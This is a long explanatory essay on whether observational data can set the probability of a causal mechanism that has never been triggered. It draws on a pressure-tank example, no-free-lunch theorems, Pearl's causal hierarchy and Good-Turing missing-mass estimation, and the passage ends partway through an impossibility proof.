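# Can data fix the probability of a causal mechanism that has never been observed?

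## What it means to give a probability to a cause no one has seen at work

Engineers, regulators and insurers sometimes need the probability of a harm whose cause has never been observed, for example to decide whether to build a plant or license a drug. Risk estimates usually start from counts, such as fires per thousand buildings or valve failures per year of service, but such a cause leaves nothing to count. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether data can ever supply this probability, or whether it always comes from assumptions made before looking at the data.

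### A tank that has never burst

Suppose a factory owns a steel tank. Workers have filled it 10,000 times, never above 60 bar, and it has held every time. An engineer suspects that one weld has a flaw that would open at 80 bar and burst the tank.

A structural causal model (SCM) describes such a system with one equation per variable. Under the definition in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), each equation computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the tank, three equations will do:

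- pressure := the operator's setting + noise
- strain in the wall := a constant × pressure + noise
- burst := some function of pressure

A mechanism is the rule on the right-hand side of one such equation. The engineer is worried about the rule for bursting, which has two candidates: either the tank holds at every pressure the factory might use, or it holds below 80 bar and bursts at 80 bar and above. These two make up the hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses to which the engineer can give any probability. The prior is the probability she gives each hypothesis before she looks at the 10,000 fillings, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The likelihood, which connects the two, is how probable the observed fillings would be if a given hypothesis were true.

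The suspected flaw is an untriggered mechanism. It may exist, but the conditions that would set it off occur nowhere in the data.

### Three grades of novelty

Some causes that no one has seen at work are much harder to give a probability to than others. The easiest case is a known mechanism that has not yet occurred in the system being studied. For example, a weld may never have failed in a particular tank, but welds have failed in other tanks, and metallurgists can write down the equation for the failure. An engineer can start from how often the flaws that cause such failures occur in similar welds, if she accepts that her tank resembles the others.

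A new combination of known mechanisms requires a further assumption. Suppose metallurgists know how the steel behaves in frost and pump engineers know how a surge raises the pressure, but no surge has ever occurred on a frosty night. An analyst can put both equations into one SCM and compute the result, provided that each equation stays the same when the other part of the system changes. This assumption is called the principle of independent mechanisms. *Information-Theoretic Approximation to Causal Models* (2020) states it roughly as the principle that a change in a variable does not change the underlying causal mechanism. The principle is an assumption about the world and can be false. If frost and surge interact in a way that neither equation contains, the combination has an additional mechanism that the model omits.

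Other mechanisms have never been conceived, such as a reaction between the tank's lining and a contaminant that no chemist has described. The engineer's hypothesis space does not include such a mechanism, so she has given it either no prior or a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule a prior of zero stays zero whatever the data. At best she can set aside some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of her explicit hypotheses is true, but it is hard to say what data to expect if it is true.

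### Why silence below the trigger leaves the odds alone

For the weld, at least, the engineer has a definite hypothesis. Write M for the hypothesis that the flaw exists and D for the record of 10,000 fillings without a burst. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

P(M | D) / P(not M | D) = [ P(D | M) / P(D | not M) ] × [ P(M) / P(not M) ]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the last bracket is the prior odds. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, and the data affect the comparison only through it.

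The flaw, if it exists, opens only at 80 bar, and no filling went above 60, so the tank was certain to survive all 10,000 fillings whether or not the flaw exists. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, their ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the tank could also burst from ordinary wear, both likelihoods would fall below 1 by the same factor, so their ratio would still be 1.

Suppose the engineer began with a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. After 10,000 silent fillings her posterior is still 1%, and another 10 million fillings at 60 bar would not change it. A colleague who began at 20% would stay at 20%, so no amount of such testing would bring their probabilities closer together.

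The result changes completely if the tests can reach the trigger. Suppose the pump surges now and then, so that each filling has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing 80 bar. If the flaw exists, the chance of 10,000 fillings without a burst is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.000045. The likelihood ratio is then 0.000045 as well, since a sound tank survives for certain, and the posterior drops from 1% to about 5 in 10 million. Intermediate cases fall between the two:

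| Chance that one filling reaches the trigger | Chance of 10,000 silent fillings if the flaw exists | Posterior, from a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000045 | about 5 in 10 million |

The engineer also has to know or assume what is in the left-hand column. If she is 90% sure that the pump surges as described, but allows a 10% chance that it never surges at all, the probability of silence given the flaw is about 0.1 and her posterior is about 0.1%, some 2,000 times higher than it would be without the doubt. After a long safe record, most of the remaining risk can come from the possibility that the record never tested the suspected mechanism.

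Researchers in causal inference make the same point more generally. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) call two data-generating processes observationally equivalent when they produce the same distribution of observations, in which case no amount of observational data can tell them apart. They also describe the positivity condition, which says that we can learn a treatment's effect on a group from observations of that group only if the treatment has a probability above zero of occurring there. A pressure of 80 bar fails this condition because this tank never receives it.

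Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the statistician Dawid's definition, under which data cannot identify a parameter if they do not change its probability once the other parameters are fixed. This holds exactly when the likelihood does not depend on that parameter. But they add that the parameter's overall probability may still change, because the prior may link it to something that the data do inform.

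Suppose the tank's steel came from one of two batches, with even odds. The engineer believes that the flaw occurs in 1.9% of tanks from the brittle batch and 0.1% of tanks from the sound one, so her overall probability for the flaw is 1%. Strain readings at 60 bar then turn out to be nine times as probable for brittle steel as for sound steel. She is now 90% sure of the brittle batch, and her probability for the flaw rises to about 1.7%, though no filling has come near 80 bar. This increase depends both on the readings and on the figures of 1.9% and 0.1%, which no filling below the trigger can check. Those figures have to come from other tanks, from theory or from judgement.

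### When counting does work

Two well-known rules seem to contradict this, since both derive a small number from a record without failures. The older is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the unknown proportion of confirming cases a uniform prior, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that, with this prior, the probability that the next case also confirms is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n confirming cases and no exceptions. After 10,000 safe fillings, the chance of a burst at the next one is therefore 1 in 10,002.

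The "rule of three" gives an upper limit without a prior. If each trial independently has probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule when they report a series of operations with no complications. For the tank, the limit is 3 in 10,000.

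Both rules assume that every trial samples the hazard, and that the next trial will sample it in the same way. Statisticians call the underlying assumption exchangeability. It means that the order of the cases carries no information, so past cases can stand in for the next one. The next filling at 60 bar meets this condition, but a filling at 90 bar does not. The engineer's probability of a burst at 90 bar is still the 1% she started with, about a hundred times what the rule of succession would suggest. The two figures are compatible because the rule's figure applies only to fillings at 60 bar.

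Laplace saw the limits of his own formula. From 5,000 years of sunrises, he calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise again, but he added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands the principle that regulates the days and seasons. Knowing the mechanism can also lower the odds. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, mention that the Sun may one day engulf the Earth as a red giant. That has never happened in the record of past sunrises, so estimating when it might happen requires astronomy rather than a count of mornings.

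Even when the trials do sample the hazard, an estimate based on a count of zero depends a good deal on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) examines the case of a new contrast agent for radiology. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit, but other priors that statisticians also regard as uninformative can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. A prior centred on the old agent's risk gives a limit of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022% for the next patient.

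More patients would shrink this disagreement. Under the same family of uninformative priors, the limit ranges from almost zero to 24% with 10 patients, but is at most 1.8% with 167. But when a mechanism is untriggered, further trials of the same kind never shrink the gap between two people who started from different priors.

### Testing a predictor where the answer is known

If the probability assigned to an untriggered mechanism depends on the prior, it would help to know which priors do well. We cannot learn this from the real tank, because it either has the flaw or does not, and a single burst would hardly show whether 1% had been a better figure than 5%.

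In a synthetic world, the experimenter writes the equations and so knows the true probability. She can simulate thousands of tanks, give 3% of them a rule that bursts the tank above some threshold, and release only data from below the threshold. A tank drawn at random then has a 3% probability of having the rule. She can ask a predictor for the probability that each tank will burst, push every tank past the threshold, and compare the predictions with what happens. If the data from below the threshold give no hint of which tanks have the rule, the best possible prediction is 3% for every tank.

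In a held-out mechanism test, the experimenter also leaves a whole type of mechanism out of training and uses it only to test the predictor. For instance, the predictor might be trained on worlds with linear, periodic and saturating rules, then tested on worlds in which some rules have thresholds. To get near 3%, it would now have to generalize from the mechanisms in its training to a new one.

Holding out a mechanism is a stricter test than the usual one of holding out new structural causal models (SCMs). *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,200 SCMs for testing how well methods recover which variables cause which. Half of each family of SCMs was published and the rest reserved for later scoring. Because the reserved SCMs come from the same families as the published ones, a method may already account for their types of mechanism. Li and colleagues also warn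 that a pretrained model's score may partly reflect overlap between the SCMs in its training data and those in the test. Such overlap would invalidate a held-out mechanism test, because a threshold mechanism, for example, is not unseen if the predictor was trained on thresholds.

### The two positions

One side holds that the probability always comes from outside the data. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any method that makes meaningful predictions begins with an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction over another when both fit the data. The no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners predict unseen cases equally well when their performance is averaged uniformly over possible worlds. Ebtekar and colleagues extend these theorems to a learner that tries to acquire its bias from earlier problems.

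The other side replies that nobody has to start from a uniform average, and that a structured prior, which favours some kinds of mechanism over others, can be enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that one can reasonably ask a learning method only to do as well as possible relative to the model its user chose. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) offers practical encouragement, reporting that a neural network trained on synthetic datasets outperforms earlier methods and generalises to real data.

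Both sides accept the arithmetic of the tank but disagree about the 1%. One side thinks experience with other tanks and boilers can give the engineer a reason to prefer 1% to 20%, while the other thinks it counts only for someone who has already assumed that this tank is like the others.

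## Proofs that data alone leave unseen cases open

The engineer's probability stayed at 1% after 10,000 safe fillings because both of her hypotheses predicted the same record. Researchers have proved much more general versions of this result. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to any learner that predicts unseen cases from seen ones, and the causal hierarchy theorem covers what observing a system can reveal about the effects of interfering with it.

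### Every predictor is wrong half the time

The first no-free-lunch theorems appeared in the 1990s, in papers by David Wolpert and by Schaffer, who called his version a conservation law. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that under a uniform distribution over problems, all learning algorithms perform equally.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A predictor is any rule that gives a guess for each possible past, and there are 128 such rules. Two of them disagree about as much as rules can. Both guess T on the first day, but afterwards one expects each bowl to be like the previous day's and the other expects the opposite.

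| History | Mistakes of "same as yesterday" | Mistakes of "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. The other 126 rules have the same tally. If all eight histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error of 1/2, because after any given past, the next bowl is tasty in half of the histories that share that past and bad in the other half, so either guess is right equally often.

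Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses does not lower the average error. If we measure error as the probability that a predictor gave to the wrong outcome, a cautious predictor has very low or very high error in fewer histories than a bold one, but its average error across all histories is still 1/2.

### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version for any finite problem by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen its values at m of them. The other n − m values are free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves one fewer value free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions have that output there. This is 1/k of the functions that fit the data, whichever output is fixed.

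In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic is modulo 19, which means that numbers wrap round after 18 as hours do on a clock. The learner sees that the function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its value at 0. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But another function fits the three points just as well:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

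The added product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. At 0 it is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f₂ predicts 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three points, including about 15 quintillion for each possible value at 0. Like the flaw in the weld, the product in f₂ makes no difference to any observation so far but changes the answer elsewhere.

The size of a function's family gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂. The function f₁ is one of only 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ in this arithmetic, while there are 130,321 functions of the form a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀. In learning theory, small families are preferable because a large one can fit a few points by luck. But f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. If f₂ is the true function, a learner does well with this family and badly with straight lines. Anyone who prefers the lines therefore needs another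 reason, such as their simplicity.

A statistician who starts with a uniform prior over all functions will give each possible value of the function at 0 a probability of 1/19, both before and after the three observations. Holding back some data for a test doesn't help her. She could randomly draw functions that fit the rest of the data until one also fit the held-back points, but its values everywhere else would still be random.

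The same counting applies to the tank. If the pressures up to 100 bar are divided into ten equal bands and the tank has held in the lowest six, there are 16 possible combinations of holding and bursting in the other four. The tank bursts between 80 and 90 bar in 8 of them, so an engineer with a uniform prior over the rules for all ten bands would put the probability of a burst there at 50%. She would also have put it at 50% for the band from 50 to 60 bar before the first filling at that pressure, however often the tank had held at 49 bar.

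### Unseen cases and fresh draws

The theorems concern only errors on inputs that were not in the training data, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error. Most of learning theory instead measures error on fresh draws from the distribution that produced the training data, and these draws may repeat inputs the learner has already seen. Wolpert excludes repeats because he is not interested in how well a learner can reproduce its own data.

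In many problems the two measures hardly differ, because repeats are rare. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the case of inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where every combination is equally probable. With fewer than a million examples, the expected difference between the two errors is less than about one in a million.

This near-equality makes it puzzling that learning theory has positive guarantees. A standard learning method, empirical risk minimization, picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data from a fixed set of candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, for every distribution of data, its expected error on fresh draws exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln F / 2n), where F is the number of rules and n the number of examples. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.02. A method that picks the rule with the most mistakes has an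 expected error equally close to that of the worst rule in the set. Yet under the no-free-lunch theorems, both methods have an average error of 1/2.

Both results are correct. The guarantee only compares a learner with the best rule in its set, and in a uniformly random world even that rule is wrong about half the time. The best and worst rules then have nearly the same error, so it matters little which one a learner approaches.

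When a mechanism has never been triggered, error on fresh draws can be a very poor guide to error on unseen cases. The tank's fillings come from a distribution that never goes above 60 bar, so fresh draws from it won't either. The rule "this tank never bursts" makes no errors on those draws, whether or not the weld has a flaw. At 80 bar the rule could be wrong, and no guarantee about fresh draws applies there, however large the sample.

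### Is a uniform average fair?

Critics of the theorems have mostly attacked the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming a uniform distribution over possible worlds amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because it makes every unseen case a fair coin toss whatever the learner has seen. All learners therefore do equally well in such a world. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected to the same kind of prior in 1950, arguing that it amounts to a principle of never letting past experience influence expectations.

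A prior can also be uniform in more than one way. Laplace's rule of succession, which uses a uniform prior over proportions, gave a probability of 1 in 10,002 for a burst at the next filling. A uniform prior over complete histories of fillings gives 1 in 2. Both priors treat all possibilities alike, but they differ in what counts as a possibility. Most engineers would find the second prior absurd for repeated fillings at the same pressure, but it is less obvious which prior to use for an untried pressure.

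In 1996 Wolpert defended the uniform average over worlds by considering all possible priors over worlds. He argued that for any two learners, each beats the other on equally many of these priors, so the uniform prior represents the average case. He concluded that the users of an algorithm had to show that the true prior favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that a uniform average over priors needs a justification just as much as a uniform average over worlds does, and that Wolpert never gave one. They also ask what a probability distribution over worlds means. If it expresses someone's beliefs, that person need not make it uniform. If it is a physical chance, no one has explained the process by which chance would select worlds.

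Wolpert's position in 2020 is easier to defend. He denies that the theorems are an argument for a uniform distribution, which he treats as a tool for proving results about other distributions. His central result is a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well the learner is aligned with the actual distribution over problems. So we cannot justify an algorithm merely by pointing out that the real world is not uniform, because a rival may do better in a non-uniform world. We need some reason to think that the world is non-uniform in a way that suits the algorithm.

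Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tries several algorithms on held-back data and keeps the one with the lowest error. In anti-cross-validation, the scientist keeps the one with the highest error. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would not prefer cross-validation, but he maintains that this preference depends on an implicit prior that no one has formalized. He also considers two universes that have produced exactly the same scientific data but differ in the results of experiments not yet done. Scientists could not tell from their data which universe they were in.

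Neither this last point nor the engineer's problem requires a uniform average. Her two hypotheses are like the two universes because they share a record but differ at 80 bar. The uniform average is relevant only if someone claims that 1% and 20% are equally good answers, or that 50% is the neutral one, and Wolpert's formula supports neither claim.

### No learner works everywhere

Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a weaker conclusion from the theorems. They conclude that every learner that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such learner does well.

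The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved an early result of this kind in 1963. For any machine that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence that it always gets wrong by running the machine at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. This sequence follows a definite rule, so a second machine can predict every digit correctly by running a copy of the first and reversing its answers.

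Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, goes further and compares how common success and failure are, again without any probability distribution over worlds. In his simplest case, a method succeeds on an infinite sequence if it predicts every digit correctly from some point on. The method and the digits up to that point then determine all the rest. There are only countably many finite beginnings (they can be listed as first, second, third and so on), so any method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, which is a larger infinity. Belot also shows that each method has an "evil twin" that succeeds on a completely different set of sequences.

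Belot also covers the case where nature produces only sequences that a computer could generate and the methods must be computable too. There are only countably many such sequences, so he uses a topological notion of size instead of counting. In this sense, failure is still incomparably more common than success.

These comparisons avoid the dispute over the uniform average, but they are not probabilities. A method that succeeds on only a tiny part of all conceivable sequences may still do very well if the sequences that occur in practice tend to lie in that part. The two sides disagree about whether we have any reason to expect this.

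### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that the weaker conclusion leaves our algorithms without justification. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies. A Bayesian algorithm needs a prior, and empirical risk minimization needs a set of candidate rules. The model makes the inductive bias explicit, and the error bound for empirical risk minimization shows how well the algorithm does relative to that model. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. With enough data, it comes close to the best algorithm on the user's list, while choosing the algorithm with the worst cross-validation score comes close to the worst.

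Their account draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of David Hume. Hume argued that all reasoning from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that experience cannot support this assumption without circularity. Sober replied that every such inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. On this view, an engineer who extrapolates from one pressure to another relies on claims about steel, not about nature as a whole.

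Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that claims about steel also need support, and that this support will involve further assumptions. They regard the resulting regress as the old problem of induction, which machine learning inherits. Their argument therefore justifies drawing a conclusion from a model and data, but it does not justify the model. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to learning from earlier problems, to show that a learner cannot escape the regress by taking its model from those problems without further assumptions.

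Even a correct model may not be enough for an untriggered mechanism. Suppose the engineer assumes that a tank which bursts at one pressure also bursts at every higher one. The 16 rules for the four upper bands then shrink to five, because the threshold lies in one of those bands or nowhere below 100 bar. Under this assumption, safe fillings at 95 bar would also show that all the lower bands are safe. But the five remaining rules fit the existing record equally well. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes would have to break the tie arbitrarily, and its guarantee about fresh draws would hold whichever rule it chose.

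With a more detailed model, the data can determine whether the tank will hold at 80 bar. If the engineer knows the strain at which this steel fails, and assumes that strain stays proportional to pressure, she can calculate the answer from readings at 60 bar. In this model, all the hypotheses that fit those readings closely also agree closely about 80 bar. But she can't check the assumption with readings at 60 bar, and a flaw that opens only at 80 would make it false.

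### What observation leaves out

The no-free-lunch theorems concern inputs that a learner has not seen. In causal problems, a learner can know exactly how often every combination of variable values occurs and still not know what would happen if someone intervened.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give the example of a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to patients with high blood pressure. About 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Only resistant patients in this example get high blood pressure, so doctors mostly give the drug to people it helps.

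To calculate the effect of an intervention in an SCM, we replace one variable's equation with a constant and leave the others unchanged. P(Y | do(X = 1)) means the probability of Y after someone has set X to 1, while P(Y | X = 1) means the probability of Y among cases in which X happened to be 1. For the drug, the probability of survival is 25% under the first definition and 74% under the second.

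Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers:

- association, or what we can expect to see
- intervention, or what would happen if we acted
- counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had gone differently

A higher layer collapses to a lower one for a given SCM if every SCM that matches the given one on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. Enough data from the lower layer would then answer every question in the higher one. The causal hierarchy theorem states that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs has probability zero of having such a collapse.

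The objection to uniform averages has much less force here, even though "almost never" also refers to a measure over models. The theorem allows any smooth distribution, and the step from observation to intervention does not need a distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every SCM there is another with the same observational distribution but different effects of intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) includes the same result, that the observational layer never fully determines the interventional one.

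### Two models with the same data

Bareinboim and colleagues also give a pair of models small enough to check by hand. Let X be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Two hidden factors, U₁ and U₂, are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Model A has these equations:

- X := U₁
- Y := U₂

Model B has these:

- X := 1 if U₁ = U₂, and 0 otherwise
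- Y := 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1; and 0 otherwise

There are only four kinds of patient, one for each result of the two coins, and all four are equally common.

| U₁, U₂ | X, Y observed in A | X, Y observed in B | Y in A if everyone is treated | Y in B if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
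| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of treatment (X) and recovery (Y) occurs in a quarter of patients, so the two look unrelated. But if a doctor treats everyone, half of the patients recover in model A and three quarters in model B.

The extra recoveries in model B come from the second condition in its equation for Y, under which treatment cures patients whose coins are 0 and 1. Without intervention, this mechanism is never triggered, because model B gives treatment only to patients whose coins match.

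Records of a million more patients would leave the odds between the two models at their prior values, as with the fillings at 60 bar. A larger sample reduces our doubt about which distribution produced it, but here we could know the distribution exactly and still not know which model is true.

Models that produce the same data can predict different effects even without a hidden cure. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, three variables form a chain. In one version, X is a fair coin, Z copies X with occasional errors, and Y copies Z with occasional errors. In the other, the chain runs from Y through Z to X. With suitable error rates, the two versions produce the same distribution over all three variables. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 82% in the first version. In the second, the probability stays at 50% because X is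 at the end of the chain and affects nothing.

### Which experiments and assumptions help

A randomized trial can separate models A and B, which even a million passive records cannot do. The researcher replaces the equation for X with a coin flip independent of U₁ and U₂, so that some patients with coins 0 and 1 finally receive the treatment. Each recovery among treated patients multiplies the odds in favour of model B by 1.5, and each failure halves them. If she treats 100 patients and 75 recover, the results together multiply the odds in favour of B by about 480,000.

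The trial works because it triggers the mechanism. An experiment that never triggers it is no better than observation, even with perfect randomization. If the engineer set the tank's pressure at random between 40 and 60 bar, she could learn the effect of pressure in that range, but her probability for the flaw would still be 1%. To learn about the flaw, she would have to test at 80 bar, using this tank or one she has reason to think is similar. For some catastrophes, running such a test would mean causing the catastrophe.

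Even ideal trials leave some counterfactual questions open. Consider a third model, C, in which X := U₁ as in model A, but Y equals U₂ for treated patients and 1 − U₂ for untreated ones. In both models, half of patients recover if a researcher treats them and half recover if the researcher does not, so no trial can distinguish the models. Suppose a treated patient dies. Without treatment, the patient would still have died in model A but would have survived in model C. Determining whether the treatment caused the death therefore requires knowledge of the mechanism that a trial cannot provide.

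When an experiment is impossible, researchers can instead assume something about the causal structure. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a question, some data and a model that encodes assumptions about the SCM, and determines whether the assumptions and data are enough to answer the question.

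To decide between models A and B, it would be enough to assume that recovery does not influence treatment and that no hidden factor influences both. This rules out model B, where both coins affect both variables. The probability of recovery under treatment is then the observed recovery rate among treated patients, which is one half. The records cannot justify this assumption, because they fit model B just as well. To justify it, a doctor would have to know something about how patients came to be treated.

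According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, researchers justify such assumptions either by appealing to expert knowledge or by arguing that an assumption excludes only a negligible part of the possible models, often one of measure zero. Researchers who try to recover causal structure from observations often assume faithfulness, which means roughly that variables are independent in the data only if the causal structure makes them so, and not because several influences happen to cancel. Faithfulness would rule out model B, where treatment affects recovery but the two are independent in the records. That seems reasonable, because this independence depends on an exact balance that a small change in the coins would upset.

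The same assumption would be dangerous for the tank. The tank never burst in 10,000 fillings, so bursting never varied with pressure, and a researcher who assumed faithfulness would conclude that pressure has no effect on bursting. A flaw that opens at 70, 80 or 95 bar would leave the record unchanged without any delicate balance, so the engineer cannot dismiss the flaw as an improbable coincidence.

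## Estimating the total probability of kinds not yet seen

The engineer cannot learn from safe fillings whether one particular weld would fail at 80 bar, but she could ask how probable it is that the next incident at the factory will have a cause that has never appeared in its records. Statisticians call this the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of outcome that have not yet appeared in a sample. They can estimate it without a prior or a list of possible causes. This is the strongest statistical argument that data carry information about the unseen.

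### Counting the causes seen once

Suppose investigators have found the cause of each of 1,000 incidents at a company's plants. They found 50 different causes, 12 of which appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the number of incidents, so the next incident has an estimated 1.2% probability of having a new cause.

*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) credits the idea largely to Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code. His statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published it in 1953. Turing had shown Good a simple argument for the formula, but Good later forgot the details.

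One way to see why the formula works is to set aside each of the 1,000 incidents in turn and check whether its cause appears among the other 999. The cause is missing only if it was recorded exactly once, which is true of 12 incidents. Someone who had seen only the other 999 would therefore have been surprised by a new cause in 12 of the 1,000 trials. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) treats the formula as a case of this leave-one-out method and extends the method to many other events that depend on the sample.

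The algebra is short. If a cause has probability p, the chance that it appears exactly once in n incidents is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, since any of the n incidents could be the one that has it and the other n − 1 must not. Adding this up over all causes gives the expected number of causes seen once. Dividing by n then gives:

expected Good–Turing estimate = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term on the right is the chance that a cause is absent from n − 1 incidents, multiplied by the chance that the next incident has it. The sum, which is the estimate's average value, is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 incidents rather than n. With 1,000 incidents, this makes the estimate too high on average by at most 0.04 percentage points, however many causes exist and whatever their probabilities.

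For a single record, Chang and colleagues give a standard error of √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ is the number of causes seen once and N₂ the number seen twice. If 6 causes appeared twice, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.2%. If no cause had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but one of their intervals would still extend to 0.37%, close to the 0.3% that the rule of three gives for 1,000 trials without a failure.

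*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) reports simulations in which the estimate closely followed the true missing mass. The samples came from two artificial distributions, one with equally probable kinds and one whose probabilities fell geometrically. For every distribution, the estimate's mean squared error is at most of order 1/n, so its typical error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

This guarantee assumes only that the incidents are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it applies to new draws from the source that produced the record, while the theorems apply to particular cases not in the record.

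### When a small error is too large

The guarantee limits the additive error, which is the difference between the estimate and the truth. For rare events, this can be the wrong measure. If the true missing mass is 1 in a million and the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the additive error is less than 0.01 percentage points, but an insurer using that estimate would expect 100 times as many claims from new causes as it should.

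Relative error measures this kind of mistake:

relative error = | estimate ÷ true missing mass − 1 |

In the insurer's case it is 99. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) uses relative error because the quantities it estimates are so small. Another reason to use it is that the missing mass usually tends to zero as the record grows. An analyst who always answered "zero" would then have an additive error that also tended to zero, but a relative error that stayed at 100%.

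By this measure, the company's estimate of 1.2% is rather uncertain, since the top of its confidence interval is about nine times the bottom. Intervals guaranteed for every distribution are even wider. Chang and colleagues calculate that the earliest such interval, published by McAllester and Schapire in 2000, extends more than 100 percentage points either side of the estimate unless the sample is larger than 5,000.

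More data would narrow these intervals. What matters for rare causes is whether more data would also bring the relative error down to zero.

### Two distributions with the same record

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the total probability of unseen kinds with a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows. For any method, there is some distribution on which the relative error has at least a fixed positive probability of exceeding a fixed amount at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

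Their proof begins with causes whose probabilities fall by half at each step: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They then divide each step after the first between two causes, giving a quarter of its probability to one and three quarters to the other. Consider two distributions that differ only in how they divide the 1/8:

| Cause | Probability in A | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| 2 | 2/32 | 2/32 |
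| 3 | 6/32 | 6/32 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 3/32 |
| 5 | 3/32 | 1/32 |
| All later causes together | 4/32 | 4/32 |

Suppose a record of 26 incidents contains only causes 1 to 4. The missing mass is then the total probability of cause 5 and all later causes, which is 7/32 in A and 5/32 in B. A statistician who has only the record must give the same estimate in both cases, so her estimate will be off by at least a sixth of the true value for at least one of the two distributions.

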